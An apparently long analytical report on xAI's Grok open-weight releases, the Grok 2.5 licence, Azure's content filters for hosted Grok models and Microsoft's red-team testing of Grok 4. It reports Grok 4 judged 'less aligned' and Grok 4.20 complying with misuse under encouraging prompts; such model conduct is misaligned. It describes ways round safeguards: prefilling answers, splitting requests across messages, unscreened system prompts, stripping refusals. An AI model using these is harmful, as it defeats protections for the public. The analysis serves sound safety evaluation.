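Training a full chat model would take much longer than four hours, because a developer would need far more varied examples and would have to teach refusals separately. Still, the experiment suggests that a small company could have afforded the computing. It was probably harder to collect good training data and to justify the effort. Asif and colleagues found that Grok-1 scored 41% on college mathematics and 44% on global facts in a standard multiple-choice test, against 46% and 51% for the much smaller Mixtral. They tested only three subjects, so this is weak evidence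 about the model as a whole, but the scores gave developers little reason to work with such a large model.

BTW Media reported that the search company Perplexity planned to fine-tune Grok-1 for paying subscribers. There is no clear record that Perplexity released the result, or that anyone else released a general chat version. There is also no well-documented public service that hosted Grok-1 with its own filters. Companies may have done either privately, since the licence does not require them to tell anyone.

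### The case for the release and the case against it

Musk gave openness as his reason for the release. He had helped found OpenAI and complained that it had turned from an open-source non-profit into a closed company that Microsoft effectively controlled. Verdict connected the release to this criticism. Musk had also recently sued OpenAI, and VentureBeat thought that giving away Grok would help him in the dispute. These motives are compatible, and none depended on whether a base model was safe to release.

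Supporters of open-source software praised the release. Developers got a very large model that they could study and adapt without undoing another company's choices about tone or refusals. However, xAI withheld the training data and code, so outsiders could run the model but not reproduce it or check what it had learned from.

Daws (2024) reported that unnamed critics worried unrestricted access would make misuse easier. There was little evidence for or against this concern. xAI reported scores of 73% for Grok-1, 70% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4 on the full version of the test that Asif and colleagues had sampled. An ordinary criminal could already get help from better models, but those models might refuse him and their owners could close his account, neither of which would happen with Grok-1.

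Another response was that hardly anyone could run Grok-1. A reader on the technology site Slashdot (2024) wrote that it was too big for home use. Willison estimated that it needed about 320 GB of GPU memory, and Asif and colleagues recommended eight A100s with 80 GB each. Home graphics cards typically had 24 GB or less.

This argument was good for casual users but poor for determined ones. In the Hugging Face thread, one user reported running one of Arki05's compressed versions on a rented machine with two Nvidia H100 processors for $4 to $6 an hour, or at most $144 a day. Another user got the model to work on a computer with 16 GB of ordinary memory, but extremely slowly.

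Since Grok-1's release, desktop computers have become able to run large models. The closest comparison to Grok-1 is Grok 2.5, which has 270 billion weights. Unsloth's *Grok 2* describes a compressed version that runs on one Mac with 128 GB of memory and produces at least five tokens a second, which is slow but usable.

| Model and version | Size of the files | Hardware reported |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1, xAI's release | 318 GB | Eight 80 GB GPUs |
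| Grok-1, the compressed version Arki05 recommends | 125 GB | Two 80 GB GPUs |
| Grok 2.5, Unsloth's compressed version | 118 GB | One Mac with 128 GB of memory |

Arki05's smallest version of Grok-1 is 112 GB, so it would probably fit on the same Mac. Larger models now run on privately owned machines too. In *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, Weinbach (2025) reported 25 tokens a second on linked Macs from Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

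Small models have also become much better, which probably matters more. In 2026 Willison ran Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B from a 16.8 GB file, about a nineteenth the size of the Grok-1 download. Alibaba claims that it beats the company's earlier 397-billion-weight model on the main coding tests. A model like this is almost certainly more useful than a base model from October 2023. Someone looking for a model to misuse would now have little reason to choose Grok-1, except that it has no refusals to get around.

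## Grok 2.5: post-trained weights under a restrictive licence

xAI's second open-weight release was a finished chat model. On 23 August 2025 Musk announced on X that Grok 2.5, which he called the company's best model of the previous year, was now open source. Dataconomy's *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (2025) reproduces the post, in which he also promised to open Grok 3 in about six months. xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face uses the older name and describes a model that the company trained and used in 2024. Both names refer to the same weights.

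### What the download contains

xAI tells users to expect 42 files totalling about 500 GB. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, counts 539 GB in 39 weight files. The two sizes probably agree, because 539 billion bytes is about 502 gibibytes, a slightly larger unit that many computers label "GB". Grok 2.5 has fewer weights than Grok-1, about 270 billion, but xAI stored each one in two bytes instead of one, so the download is bigger.

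Running the model as xAI intends requires SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, and eight GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory each. xAI's launch command compresses the weights to one byte each, so they take up about 34 GB on each GPU and leave some room for the text being processed. xAI divided the files for exactly eight GPUs, and Spheron warns that anyone using fewer must divide them again by hand, without official support. Dell's catalogue lists one compatible server and marks the model as deprecated.

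Other developers have made Grok 2.5 easier to run. One option is the single Mac mentioned earlier. Unsloth says its 118 GB version also works on a computer with one 24 GB graphics card and 128 GB of ordinary memory, which someone could build at home.

The most important difference from Grok-1 is that these weights include post-training. xAI tells users to send requests in the model's chat format, which labels the user's text "Human", adds a separator and then the label "Assistant", after which the model writes its answer. In xAI's example, which has no system prompt, the user asks the model its name and should get the answer "Grok", so the name must come from the weights. When Grok-1 was asked who it was, it made up a UX designer called Sara.

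Whoever runs the model controls all of this text. They can leave out the labels, so the request no longer looks like the conversations in post-training. They can also write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue, which may get past a refusal the model would normally have opened with. Users of xAI's apps cannot change the underlying format in this way.

### No filter, no prompt and no test results

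xAI's release page includes no system prompt, no input filter and no safety evaluation. A chat template, the file that puts messages into the right format, can contain a default system message, so a host should check the template before assuming that the model receives no instructions at all. Even if it contains one, the host can delete it.

It's also unclear what the model is missing without a prompt. Unlike the card for Grok Code Fast 1, the release page for Grok 2.5 has no information on whether xAI used a safety prefix in training. If it did, a host has no official text for restoring it. The host can write its own refusal policy, but would have to test whether the model follows it.

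The European Open Source AI Index (2026), which records how much developers disclose about their models, lists no training data, training code or base weights for Grok 2. Researchers therefore have the post-trained model but no base model to compare it with, whereas for Grok-1 they have only the base model.

xAI has not documented how often Grok 2.5 refuses harmful requests. Its later test results begin with Grok 4 and can't substitute for Grok 2.5 results, because xAI changed the training, prompts and filters between the two models.

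Complaints about Grok from the time don't help much either. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) describes violent and misleading pictures from the first Grok-2 beta. Those pictures came from Flux, a Black Forest Labs image model that isn't part of this download. When Grok 2.5 came out, Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* connected the release with Grok's hateful outputs and its habit of consulting Musk's posts on contentious questions. That habit belonged to newer versions and needs access to X, which a downloaded copy doesn't have. The hateful outputs are a better reason for caution, but they came from a hosted product with its own instructions.

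*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that many developers train their models on people's judgments of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), partly so that the models break the developer's use policy less often. Meta listed the risks it wanted this training to reduce in Llama 2, and they correspond to the uses that Llama 2's licence forbids, so a company hosting the model could see which prohibitions Meta had tried to build into the weights. xAI's release page for Grok 2.5 has no such list.

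Outsiders could measure Grok 2.5's refusals with and without a refusal policy in the prompt, a comparison missing from xAI's model cards. The test would be cleaner than on any later Grok because the testers would control every word the model receives. The result would also remain valid for every unmodified copy, whereas xAI can change a hosted model at any time.

It would not necessarily apply to compressed copies. Unsloth prepares its versions with material chosen for conversation, coding and language tasks, then judges them by a multiple-choice knowledge test and by how closely their predictions match the original model's. Neither test measures refusals. Compression may leave refusals intact, but a host using a 118 GB copy of the 539 GB model should test that copy.

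### The licence, clause by clause

Grok-1's Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict how the model is used. xAI wrote its own terms for Grok 2.5 and updated them on 4 November 2025 as the *xAI Community License Agreement* (2025). Anyone who downloads or uses the model accepts these terms.

xAI grants a worldwide licence to use, copy, change and distribute the model, but can revoke it. The agreement sets no notice period and doesn't limit revocation to cases of misuse. xAI could therefore withdraw the licence from a company that has built a product on Grok 2.5, even if the company runs the model on its own machines.

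Research and non-commercial use are free. Companies may use the model commercially only if they and their affiliates abide by the "guardrails" in xAI's acceptable use policy. The agreement lists these as complying with the law, not harming people or property, and respecting guardrails and not misleading.

**Safety measures.** Section 5 makes users responsible for safety measures appropriate to their use, including filters and human oversight. This is the closest xAI comes to replacing the safeguards on its servers, but the section sets no minimum standard and requires no testing or reports. Some vagueness is sensible because a bank's chatbot and a game character would need different measures, but a host could install a very weak filter and claim to have complied.

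Section 5 also requires every user to follow the acceptable use policy, including researchers, even though the section on permitted uses doesn't apply it to them. This complicates research that trains the refusals out of Grok 2.5 to study how strong they are. Researchers may modify the model, but they must also "respect guardrails", and the agreement doesn't make clear whether that covers refusals trained into the weights or only the policy's written rules. If it covers the refusals, xAI has banned one of the most useful safety experiments on the model, but otherwise a researcher may remove the only technical safeguard in the download without breaking the licence.

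**Training other models.** Users may fine-tune Grok 2.5 (train it further), but may not use it or its outputs to train or improve any other large language model or general-purpose AI model. For example, section 2 forbids a company from having Grok 2.5 write 10,000 sample conversations and training its own chatbot on them. Yet in section 4 xAI states that the agreement does not restrict any use of the model's outputs. A court might give priority to the more specific ban, or it might interpret the contradiction against xAI, which drafted the text.

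The ban could also hinder safety work. A host might build an input filter by having Grok 2.5 write thousands of harmful requests and training a second model to recognize them. If the second model is a small classifier, the ban probably doesn't apply. But many modern filters are language models with extra training, and improving one of those with Grok's outputs comes close to what section 2 prohibits. xAI probably aimed the clause at competitors, but it makes no exception for filters.

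Anyone who distributes the model, or a product that contains it, must include the licence agreement and prominently display "Powered by xAI". As a result, xAI's name appears on products whose safeguards it did not choose or check.

The licence ends immediately if the user breaches it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete every copy, including modified versions. It also ends if the user sues anyone over a claim that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. Disputes go to the courts of Tarrant County, Texas. The agreement gives no rights to third parties, so someone harmed by a modified copy of Grok can't use the agreement to enforce xAI's rules.

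### What changed in November 2025

The training ban is the only clause of the August licence that can be compared word for word with the November version, because a commenter quoted it in the forum discussion *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*. The August clause allowed fine-tuning "of Grok 2", while the November one allows fine-tuning of "xAI Materials", a broader term for whatever the company places under the agreement. Comparing the other terms means relying on press accounts from August. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) is the most detailed, and The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* adds that commercial users had to follow xAI's guidelines.

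| Term | August 2025 | 4 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Grok 2 Community License Agreement | xAI Community License Agreement |
| Revocable | Yes | Yes |
| Commercial use | If the user follows xAI's guidelines | If the user and its affiliates follow the acceptable use policy |
| Training other models | Forbidden, except for fine-tuning Grok 2 | Forbidden, except for fine-tuning "xAI Materials" |
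| "Powered by xAI" label | Required | Required |
| User must supply safety measures | Not mentioned in the press accounts | Yes |
| User must delete copies after a breach | Not mentioned in the press accounts | Yes |

The main restrictions were apparently in the licence from the start. xAI may have added the last two duties in November, or journalists may have left them out because they were more interested in whether the model was really open source. Tech Newsday thought it was not. The label also matters legally, because the EU exempts some open-source models from certain duties.

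The clearest change is that xAI can now use the licence for several models instead of one. The November text applies to any materials that xAI designates, then defines those materials for Grok 2. This would make sense as preparation for releasing Grok 3, which Musk had promised for about three months later, but xAI may only have been tidying up its documents.

### Enforcing the licence against someone xAI can't see

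A downloaded model sends nothing back to xAI. As of 24 August 2026, the release page had recorded 7,813 downloads in the previous month, but that count does not show whether or how people used the files. It also excludes copies downloaded from elsewhere. *grok-2-GGUF*, a set of compressed versions from the Hugging Face user cooonhwe, recorded 1,709 downloads in one month. xAI's page links to ten sets of compressed versions and seven models that others have trained further.

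Suppose a start-up sells a customer-service chatbot based on Grok 2.5, with the required label but no filter. Customers discover that it will write convincing fraudulent emails and post the results. xAI can now identify the company, tell it that its licence has ended, demand that it delete the model and sue if it refuses. A letter may be enough, because the start-up has a reputation and probably some money to lose. xAI can stop the product this way, but only after the emails are public.

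If the same emails come from a fraudster using a Mac at home, xAI is unlikely to find out. The emails won't carry the label, and an investigator would have trouble proving which model wrote them. His licence ended when he broke the rules, but the model still works. He already risks prosecution for fraud, so a civil claim from xAI is unlikely to deter him.

An intermediate case is someone who removes the refusals and uploads the result under an invented name. xAI can see the upload and ask Hugging Face to take it down for breaching the licence. It can't reach people who have already downloaded the model, and they can upload it again. Those people would also be bound by the licence, at least formally, since anyone who distributes a modified version must include it.

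The licence may therefore most affect the people least likely to cause serious harm. A law-abiding company has to consider revocation and the ambiguous rules on outputs, and may choose a model with simpler terms, while a criminal can ignore the licence entirely. The terms still have some value, because careless companies can also do damage, and section 5 at least makes clear that filters are their responsibility.

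The licence names X.AI LLC as the licensor, but the company was calling itself SpaceXSI by 27 October 2026, the date of its consumer terms (SpaceXSI, *Terms of Service*, 2026). The new name probably doesn't release anyone from the licence, because the agreement allows xAI to transfer it to another company, including in a merger.

### Does an outdated model add much risk?

The usual defence of a release like this is that the model is already behind its rivals. The argument rests on marginal risk, the harm that people can do with the model beyond what they could do without it. Withholding Grok 2.5 protects nobody if criminals can download a better model.

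The evidence for this defence was strong in August 2025 and is stronger now. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* noted that Chinese models such as Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 already led other open models. Their successors are far ahead of them. Willison's *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about ten times as many as Grok 2.5.

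Demand also looks low. In August 2026, none of the paid inference providers listed by Hugging Face offered Grok 2.5, although 92 users had asked for one to host it. Seven further-trained versions in a year isn't many for such a well-known model. The hardware requirements and the licence probably put many people off.

Grok 2.5 is easier to misuse than Grok-1 because its released weights are already post-trained. A fraudster doesn't need to collect training examples or phrase his prompts as text for the model to continue. He can ask for what he wants in plain language, and if the model refuses, he can keep trying without losing an account. A model from 2024 is good enough to write scam messages or help harass someone.

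xAI also can't take the weights back. If researchers discover next year that Grok 2.5 repeats private information from its training data, xAI can revoke the licence but can't repair the copies. With a hosted model it could add a filter the same day.

Both points are correct, but neither shows that Grok 2.5 makes things worse, because Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 are also finished, downloadable and impossible to recall. A fraudster who lost access to Grok 2.5 would lose very little. The defence therefore works for most of the misuse that people worry about, especially weapons and hacking, where a more capable model would be more useful to an attacker. It works less well for harms particular to this model, such as leaks of private information from its training data, because a better model from another company is no substitute. xAI disclosed neither the data nor any test for such leaks, so outsiders can't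 easily tell whether this is a real problem.

The defence has a more serious weakness as a general policy. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) describes xAI's practice as opening older models once newer ones are stable, so a model qualifies because of its age, whatever it can do. Grok 2.5 was probably harmless enough when it became outdated, but Grok 4.6 will become outdated too, and xAI considered its hacking ability serious enough to have outside evaluators test it and to add specific safeguards. Other companies may have released equally capable weights by then, and the defence would hold again, but xAI would need to check this for each model rather than assume it from the model's age.

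A good check would compare the model's performance on dangerous tasks, with its refusals removed, against that of the best open-weight models already available. If the model did no better, the developer could publish the result and release the weights with some confidence. xAI's page for Grok 2.5 contains no such comparison, though the result would very likely have been reassuring.

### The promise to open Grok 3

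A release six months after Musk's August 2025 post would have come in late February 2026, about a year after xAI unveiled Grok 3 in February 2025. The Grok 2.5 weights also came out about a year after the first Grok-2 beta.

On Sunday 8 February 2026, about two weeks before the release pledged in August was due, an X user asked Musk whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". This only repeated the pledge, without giving a date. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) took the answer to mean that the release would come soon, and TechBriefly wrongly wrote that it fulfilled the pledge.

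xAI missed the deadline. 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, was online in late July 2026 and reports that the company had still not released the model, which people could use mainly through proprietary services. A summary of a Reddit thread is weak evidence, but a public release of Grok 3's weights would have been easy for its participants to find. By then the release was about five months late.

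The promise appears to have remained unkept in December 2026. No dated report after July confirms this directly, so a late and little-noticed release can't be ruled out completely.

xAI did publish other things in the meantime, which makes the word "open-source" in headlines about the company easy to misread. In January 2026 it released the code of the Grok-powered algorithm that chooses posts for X users' feeds. In July it released the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, connected that release to complaints that the tool had been uploading users' entire folders to xAI's cloud storage, in one case including passwords and private documents. Publishing the code let outsiders inspect what the tool does on their computers. But neither release contains the weights of a Grok model, so neither lets anyone run Grok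 without xAI.

The delay is hard to explain by safety concerns alone. By the argument from age, Grok 3 became easier to release every month as other companies published stronger open models. xAI may have had commercial reasons, since customers who can download a model have less reason to pay for it, or it may have had other priorities. If it does release Grok 3, it could use the November licence, and hosts would again have to supply the filters. They would also have to test how well the model refuses harmful requests, unless xAI publishes test results with the weights this time.

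## How Microsoft's content filters work on a hosted Grok model

On 19 May 2025, three months before Musk promised to release Grok 3's weights, Microsoft added Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini to Azure AI Foundry. It announced them at its Build conference, although Musk had made Microsoft a defendant in his lawsuit against OpenAI the year before. GeekWire (2025) reported that Microsoft hosts the models and bills for them itself. After a short free preview, Microsoft charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Grok 3.

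Under this arrangement, Microsoft controls the system around the weights, including the filters. *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (Sambasivam, 2025) presented content filtering as an option, with safety settings that customers could turn down for research or up for a public app. It did not mention xAI's safety prefix or input filters. Microsoft's current documentation describes a stricter policy, in which every model has a default set of filters and customers must ask permission to remove them.

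### From the prompt to the answer

Azure AI Content Safety consists mainly of classifiers, models that sort text into categories instead of writing it. Microsoft runs them alongside Grok without changing Grok's weights. The customer controls them through a guardrail, Microsoft's term for a named group of settings that specify which risks to look for, where to look and what to do about them.

The classifiers check each user message before Grok processes it. They rate the message as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, the filter blocks messages rated medium or high. A separate detector classifies each message as a jailbreak attempt or not.

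If the message passes, Grok writes an answer, and the classifiers rate the answer too. Other detectors check it for known text, such as song lyrics, and for code from public repositories. Microsoft wrote its list of default detectors for OpenAI's models, but the default guardrail on a Grok model probably includes the same ones.

Some detectors are off unless the customer turns them on. One looks for indirect attacks, which are instructions hidden in a document the model reads. It works only if the customer's software marks which part of the prompt is the document. Another compares the answer with the customer's source material to catch invented facts. Microsoft estimates that each round of checks takes 50 to 100 milliseconds.

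According to the documentation, the four harm classifiers check only the latest user message in a conversation's input. Someone could therefore spread a harmful request over several messages that seem harmless separately, and Grok would still read them together. The system prompt is not on the list of text to check either, which matters for Grok 4.20 because it went along with misuse far more often when the system prompt encouraged it. In both cases, Azure's main remaining check is on Grok's answer.

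Agents need extra attention because they use tools as well as generate text. Microsoft can also screen the commands an agent sends to its tools and the data that comes back, but this feature is in preview and works only for agents built with Microsoft's service. An agent uses the model's guardrail unless the customer gives it one of its own, which replaces the model's completely. A company could set a strict violence filter on an agent's conversations but forget to set one for its tool calls, leaving those unscreened.

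### Two requests at the default settings

Microsoft publishes definitions and examples for each severity level, so a reader can predict roughly what the filter would do with a given request.

If a novelist asks Grok for a scene in which one character stabs another, the request should reach the model, because Microsoft rates violent scenes in fiction as low severity if they don't glorify the violence. Whether the answer will pass is harder to predict, because Microsoft's definitions put graphic scenes in fiction at low but graphic depictions of violence and death at medium. A restrained scene will probably pass, and a gory one may not, so the novelist could make the same request twice and have one version blocked.

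Suppose someone asks Grok to help plan a bombing at a crowded railway station. Microsoft lists planning attacks with explosives on civilian infrastructure as high severity, so the filter should block the message before it reaches Grok. If the classifier missed it, Grok could still refuse. If Grok answered, the classifier would rate the answer too, and the filter could block it then.

These chances are less independent than they look. If the person claims to be reviewing the station's security, that claim may lead both the classifier and Grok to treat the request as harmless. The answer might then read like an ordinary safety report, so the output check could miss it too.

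### What customers can loosen, and who has to agree

Any customer can change the thresholds for prompts and answers separately. The low setting blocks content rated low, medium or high, while the high setting blocks only content rated high. The high setting would still block the station bombing, but not a request for instructions on hurting one person, which Microsoft rates as medium.

The tables in Microsoft's current documentation label the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive", which is the reverse of what they do. Microsoft makes the same mistake in advising customers to begin with higher thresholds and adjust downward as they relax the rules. An earlier Microsoft guide, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, correctly describes blocking low, medium and high content as the strictest configuration. A careful company that followed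 the newer labels could choose the high threshold for a children's app and let through everything that Microsoft rates as medium.

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off a harm filter or set it to annotate only, which means that it reports harmful content but doesn't block it. According to Microsoft, only customers managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible program can apply. The earlier guide added that customers could not become managed at that time, so a small company had no way to qualify. Approval isn't automatic. A May 2026 reply in *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, on Microsoft's support forum, reports that Microsoft turned down an application.

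The rules for the other detectors are looser. Under the earlier guide, every customer could turn off the jailbreak detector and the checks for copied text and code. That guide covered OpenAI's models, and Microsoft may apply different rules to Grok. If the same rules apply, customers can turn off the jailbreak detector without Microsoft's approval, even though Microsoft found several Grok models easier to jailbreak than others it offers.

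A customer can also choose a different guardrail for a single request by naming it there. This is useful for a company that serves both doctors and the public from the same copy of Grok. It also means the model's main settings don't show which filters were on for a particular answer.

Microsoft's documentation contains a conflict that directly affects Grok. *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)*, which covers the older version of the Foundry website, does not mention approval and tells customers they can switch off filtering for a hosted model with a toggle. It also warns that filtering does not run if the customer's software uses an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless the customer adds Content Safety separately.

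This fits the optional filtering that Sambasivam described for Grok 3. The newer approval rule may have replaced it, or the two may apply to different ways of setting up a model. A customer can check whether the filters are running by sending a mild test message, because Azure can return the classifiers' ratings with each answer. If no ratings come back, the filters may be off.

For several versions of Grok, turning the filters off would also break Microsoft's conditions. In its 2025 notice for Grok 4, Microsoft wrote that customers "should" use Content Safety together with safety messages. The notices for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 require both. In August 2026, the page for Grok 4.6 contained neither the recommendation nor the requirement, though the general rules on approval still applied.

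### Which harms each company's filters cover

Azure's categories only partly match those of xAI's filters for Grok 4.

| Harm | xAI's input filters for Grok 4 | Azure's default filters |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Covered | Covered by its own category |
| Child sexual abuse material | Covered | Covered by the sexual category, always rated high |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered, by technical step | No category; the violence filter may catch open threats |
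| Hate speech | Not listed | Covered |
| Adult sexual content | Not listed | Covered |
| Planning violent attacks | Not listed, apart from biological and chemical weapons | Covered by the violence category |
| Hacking and malicious software | Not covered | No category |
| Fraud | Not listed | No category |

The overlap is strongest for child sexual abuse. Microsoft rates any reference to sex with minors as high severity, so the filter should block it even at the loosest setting ordinary customers can choose. The filter covers self-harm less fully. Microsoft rates instructions for suicide as high but advice on other kinds of self-injury as medium, so a customer who sets the filter to block only high-severity content would let that advice through.

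The most important gap concerns weapons. Azure's violence filter might well stop the man in the earlier example, who openly plans to infect people with a pathogen, because Microsoft rates requests for instructions that could cause mass harm as medium severity. But if he leaves out his plan and asks only about laboratory technique, his request is no more violent than a microbiology textbook, and Microsoft rates scientific discussion as safe. xAI's filter checks for the technical step itself, so leaving out the plan would help him much less.

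Azure's filters and xAI's weapons filters seem to serve different purposes. Azure's categories mostly describe text that would offend, frighten or harm the person reading it, which is what website moderators look for. xAI's weapons filters cover information that is useful to an attacker, even if it is dull to read. Microsoft's notice *Grok 4* (2025) acknowledges that the model may produce categories of harm that Content Safety doesn't cover, but it doesn't name them.

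Azure's filters also catch some content that xAI's miss. If a Grok model on Azure had written the antisemitic posts of July 2025, the output filter would probably have blocked them. Microsoft rates praise of genocide as high severity, along with any glorification of Nazi symbols outside historical, educational or artistic settings.

Neither Azure's filter categories nor xAI's filters for Grok 4 cover hacking. Grok 4.6 has safeguards against cyberattacks on some platforms, but no source says whether Azure is one of them.

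Customers can fill some of the gaps themselves. Azure lets them add blocklists of specific words, so a company could block the names of the most dangerous pathogens, though this would also stop a student asking about the history of smallpox. Content Safety also offers custom categories, but according to an answer on Microsoft's support forum, guardrails don't include them. The customer has to call Content Safety separately and write the software that acts on the result.

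Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in other languages. Microsoft's page for a version of Grok 4.1 lists Arabic and Russian among the languages the model supports. A company serving customers in either language would be relying on filters that Microsoft hasn't tested in that language.

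### Whether Azure adds a safety prompt

Azure's filters block text but don't give Grok instructions, so they can't replace xAI's safety prefix. Microsoft's documents confirm a built-in safety prompt for only one generation of Grok.

Moneypenny (2026), in *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*, wrote that Microsoft's deployment of Grok 4.1 has a "system-applied safety prompt that cannot be disabled". Microsoft's catalogue page for the reasoning version, *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, repeats this. Neither source includes the prompt's text or identifies who wrote it. It could be xAI's prefix, a prompt by Microsoft or a mixture of the two. The catalogue page for the non-reasoning version doesn't mention the prompt, although Moneypenny's wording appears to cover both versions.

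| Model on Azure | What Microsoft's documents say about a safety prompt |
|---|---|
| Grok 3, May 2025 | Nothing in the launch post |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Customers should add safety messages |
| Grok 4 Fast, 2025 | xAI uses a fixed prefix in its own API |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, 2026 | Azure applies a safety prompt that customers can't disable |
| Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, 2026 | Customers must add safety messages |
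| Grok 4.6, 2026 | Nothing on the catalogue page |

No source establishes that xAI's input filters screen requests to any Grok model on Azure. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) describes the fixed prefix and the input filters, which a buyer could easily assume come with the model on Azure, but it places them in "the xAI API". The page for Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning lists input filters among the model's safety techniques without specifying whose servers they run on.

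Customers are responsible for adding the safety message to Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* and *grok-4.3* both warn that safety messages and Content Safety together will "probably not mitigate all the risks". Microsoft offers system prompt templates, such as one that tells the model to treat the supplied documents as its only source of facts. These templates are general-purpose, so they don't give customers the text that xAI used in training and testing.

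A customer who adds no prompt of their own to Grok 4.20 or Grok 4.3 is probably running the model without a safety prompt. Microsoft may add one without mentioning it, but it did announce the prompt for Grok 4.1, and it would have less reason to require customers to write a prompt if it already had one they couldn't remove.

### How often the filters are wrong

A filter can fail by missing harmful text or by blocking harmless text, and changing the threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other. The most detailed independent figures on Microsoft's moderation service concern hate speech. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) compared four cloud companies' services on text that people had labelled as hateful or not.

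Microsoft's results varied widely across four tests. In one, the service missed 64.0% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged 16.4% of the harmless ones. In another, it missed only 10.3% but wrongly flagged 63.6%. In the other two, it missed 28.1% and 41.9%, and wrongly flagged 20.4% and 16.9% respectively. The paper also measured how well the service separated hateful from harmless text at any threshold, and it scored between 59.8% and 75.8% on a scale where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. No choice of threshold would have made the service reliable on this material at the time, though it may have improved since.

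*Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tested five commercial moderation services, including Microsoft's, with more than five million queries, helps explain the errors. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to decide whether a text was hateful. They can therefore flag a complaint about racism that contains such a word and miss a coded insult that doesn't. All five missed too much coded hate speech, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. Azure's output filter would therefore probably catch Grok praising Hitler by name more reliably than Grok using an antisemitic code word.

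The results are better on ordinary requests. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested several filters on everyday prompts to see how often they interfered. It measured them by F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Azure scored between 0.995 and 1.000 on four of the five sets of prompts and 0.811 on the other. It scored 1.000 on a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The checks took 68 milliseconds on average, in line with Microsoft's estimate.

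These results are compatible with the high false-alarm rates for hate speech. The harmless texts in a hate-speech collection often discuss the same groups and insults as the hateful ones, which makes them hard to tell apart. Most people who ask a chatbot to summarize a report never submit such texts. A company that uses Grok to process invoices will probably see few wrong blocks, while one that uses it to moderate a forum or help abuse victims could see many. In the support thread mentioned earlier, a customer said a prompt was still blocked after they had removed everything that might look suspicious.

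None of these studies tested the filters with Grok. The closest comparison is PointGuard AI's *Azure Guardrails for DeepSeek R1*, which tested DeepSeek-R1 on Azure with and without Microsoft's filters. The model scored 8.4 out of 10 for risk without them and 8.3 with them. PointGuard AI sells security software, so it benefits from showing that Azure's protection isn't enough. The overall score also includes risks that content filters don't address, and the test did find improvements against specific threats. Even so, the results suggest that Microsoft's filters may do little for a model whose weaknesses they weren't built to catch. PointGuard AI advised keeping DeepSeek-R1 on Azure away from sensitive data and critical decisions, with or without the filters.

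## Microsoft's safety tests of Grok 4

Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4 than with Grok 3. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025, but most Azure customers could not use it until late September. Microsoft spent part of that time testing it and concluded that it was "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly. Microsoft had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults, since it earns money when customers choose Grok.

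### From the July tests to the September release

Most of the public account of those first weeks comes from one article on the technology site The Verge, *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns* (Warren, 2025), which relied on unnamed people familiar with Microsoft's plans. They said that the antisemitic posts Grok had written on X, days before Grok 4 came out, caused alarm inside Microsoft as it prepared to launch the new model. Microsoft then spent July red teaming Grok 4, or attacking it to find its weaknesses. One source called some of the early reports "very ugly". By 7 August Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a handful of customers instead of a general launch. It declined to give Warren a statement attributable to a named spokesperson.

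"Very ugly" is one person's description of some early reports. It leaves out what the testers asked for, how often Grok 4 complied and how other models did in the same tests. Dataconomy ran the story the next day, but its article, *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), summarized The Verge's report and so isn't independent confirmation.

Microsoft later confirmed part of this account in its launch post, writing that it had put Grok 4 through safety tests and compliance checks and had worked closely with xAI over the previous month "to enhance responsible design". It did not mention the posts on X or a preview. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reports that the release followed a private preview, and adds that the "MechaHitler" episode no doubt played some part in Microsoft's caution. That appears to be the site's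 own inference, so the link between the posts and the delay is plausible but still rests on Warren's sources.

Warren thought a broad release was unlikely to come soon, but it came about seven weeks after his article. Microsoft's post lists the Grok 4 Fast models, which Microsoft had announced around 24 September, as already available, so Grok 4 was probably released in the last week of September. According to Moneypenny, Microsoft did not declare the model generally available, its label for a product ready for production use, until 27 February 2026.

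The month of work with xAI did not fix the problem. Microsoft's notice on Grok 4, last updated in September, the month of the release, still included the unfavourable finding. Microsoft had evidently decided to sell the model with a warning.

### The launch post and the catalogue notice

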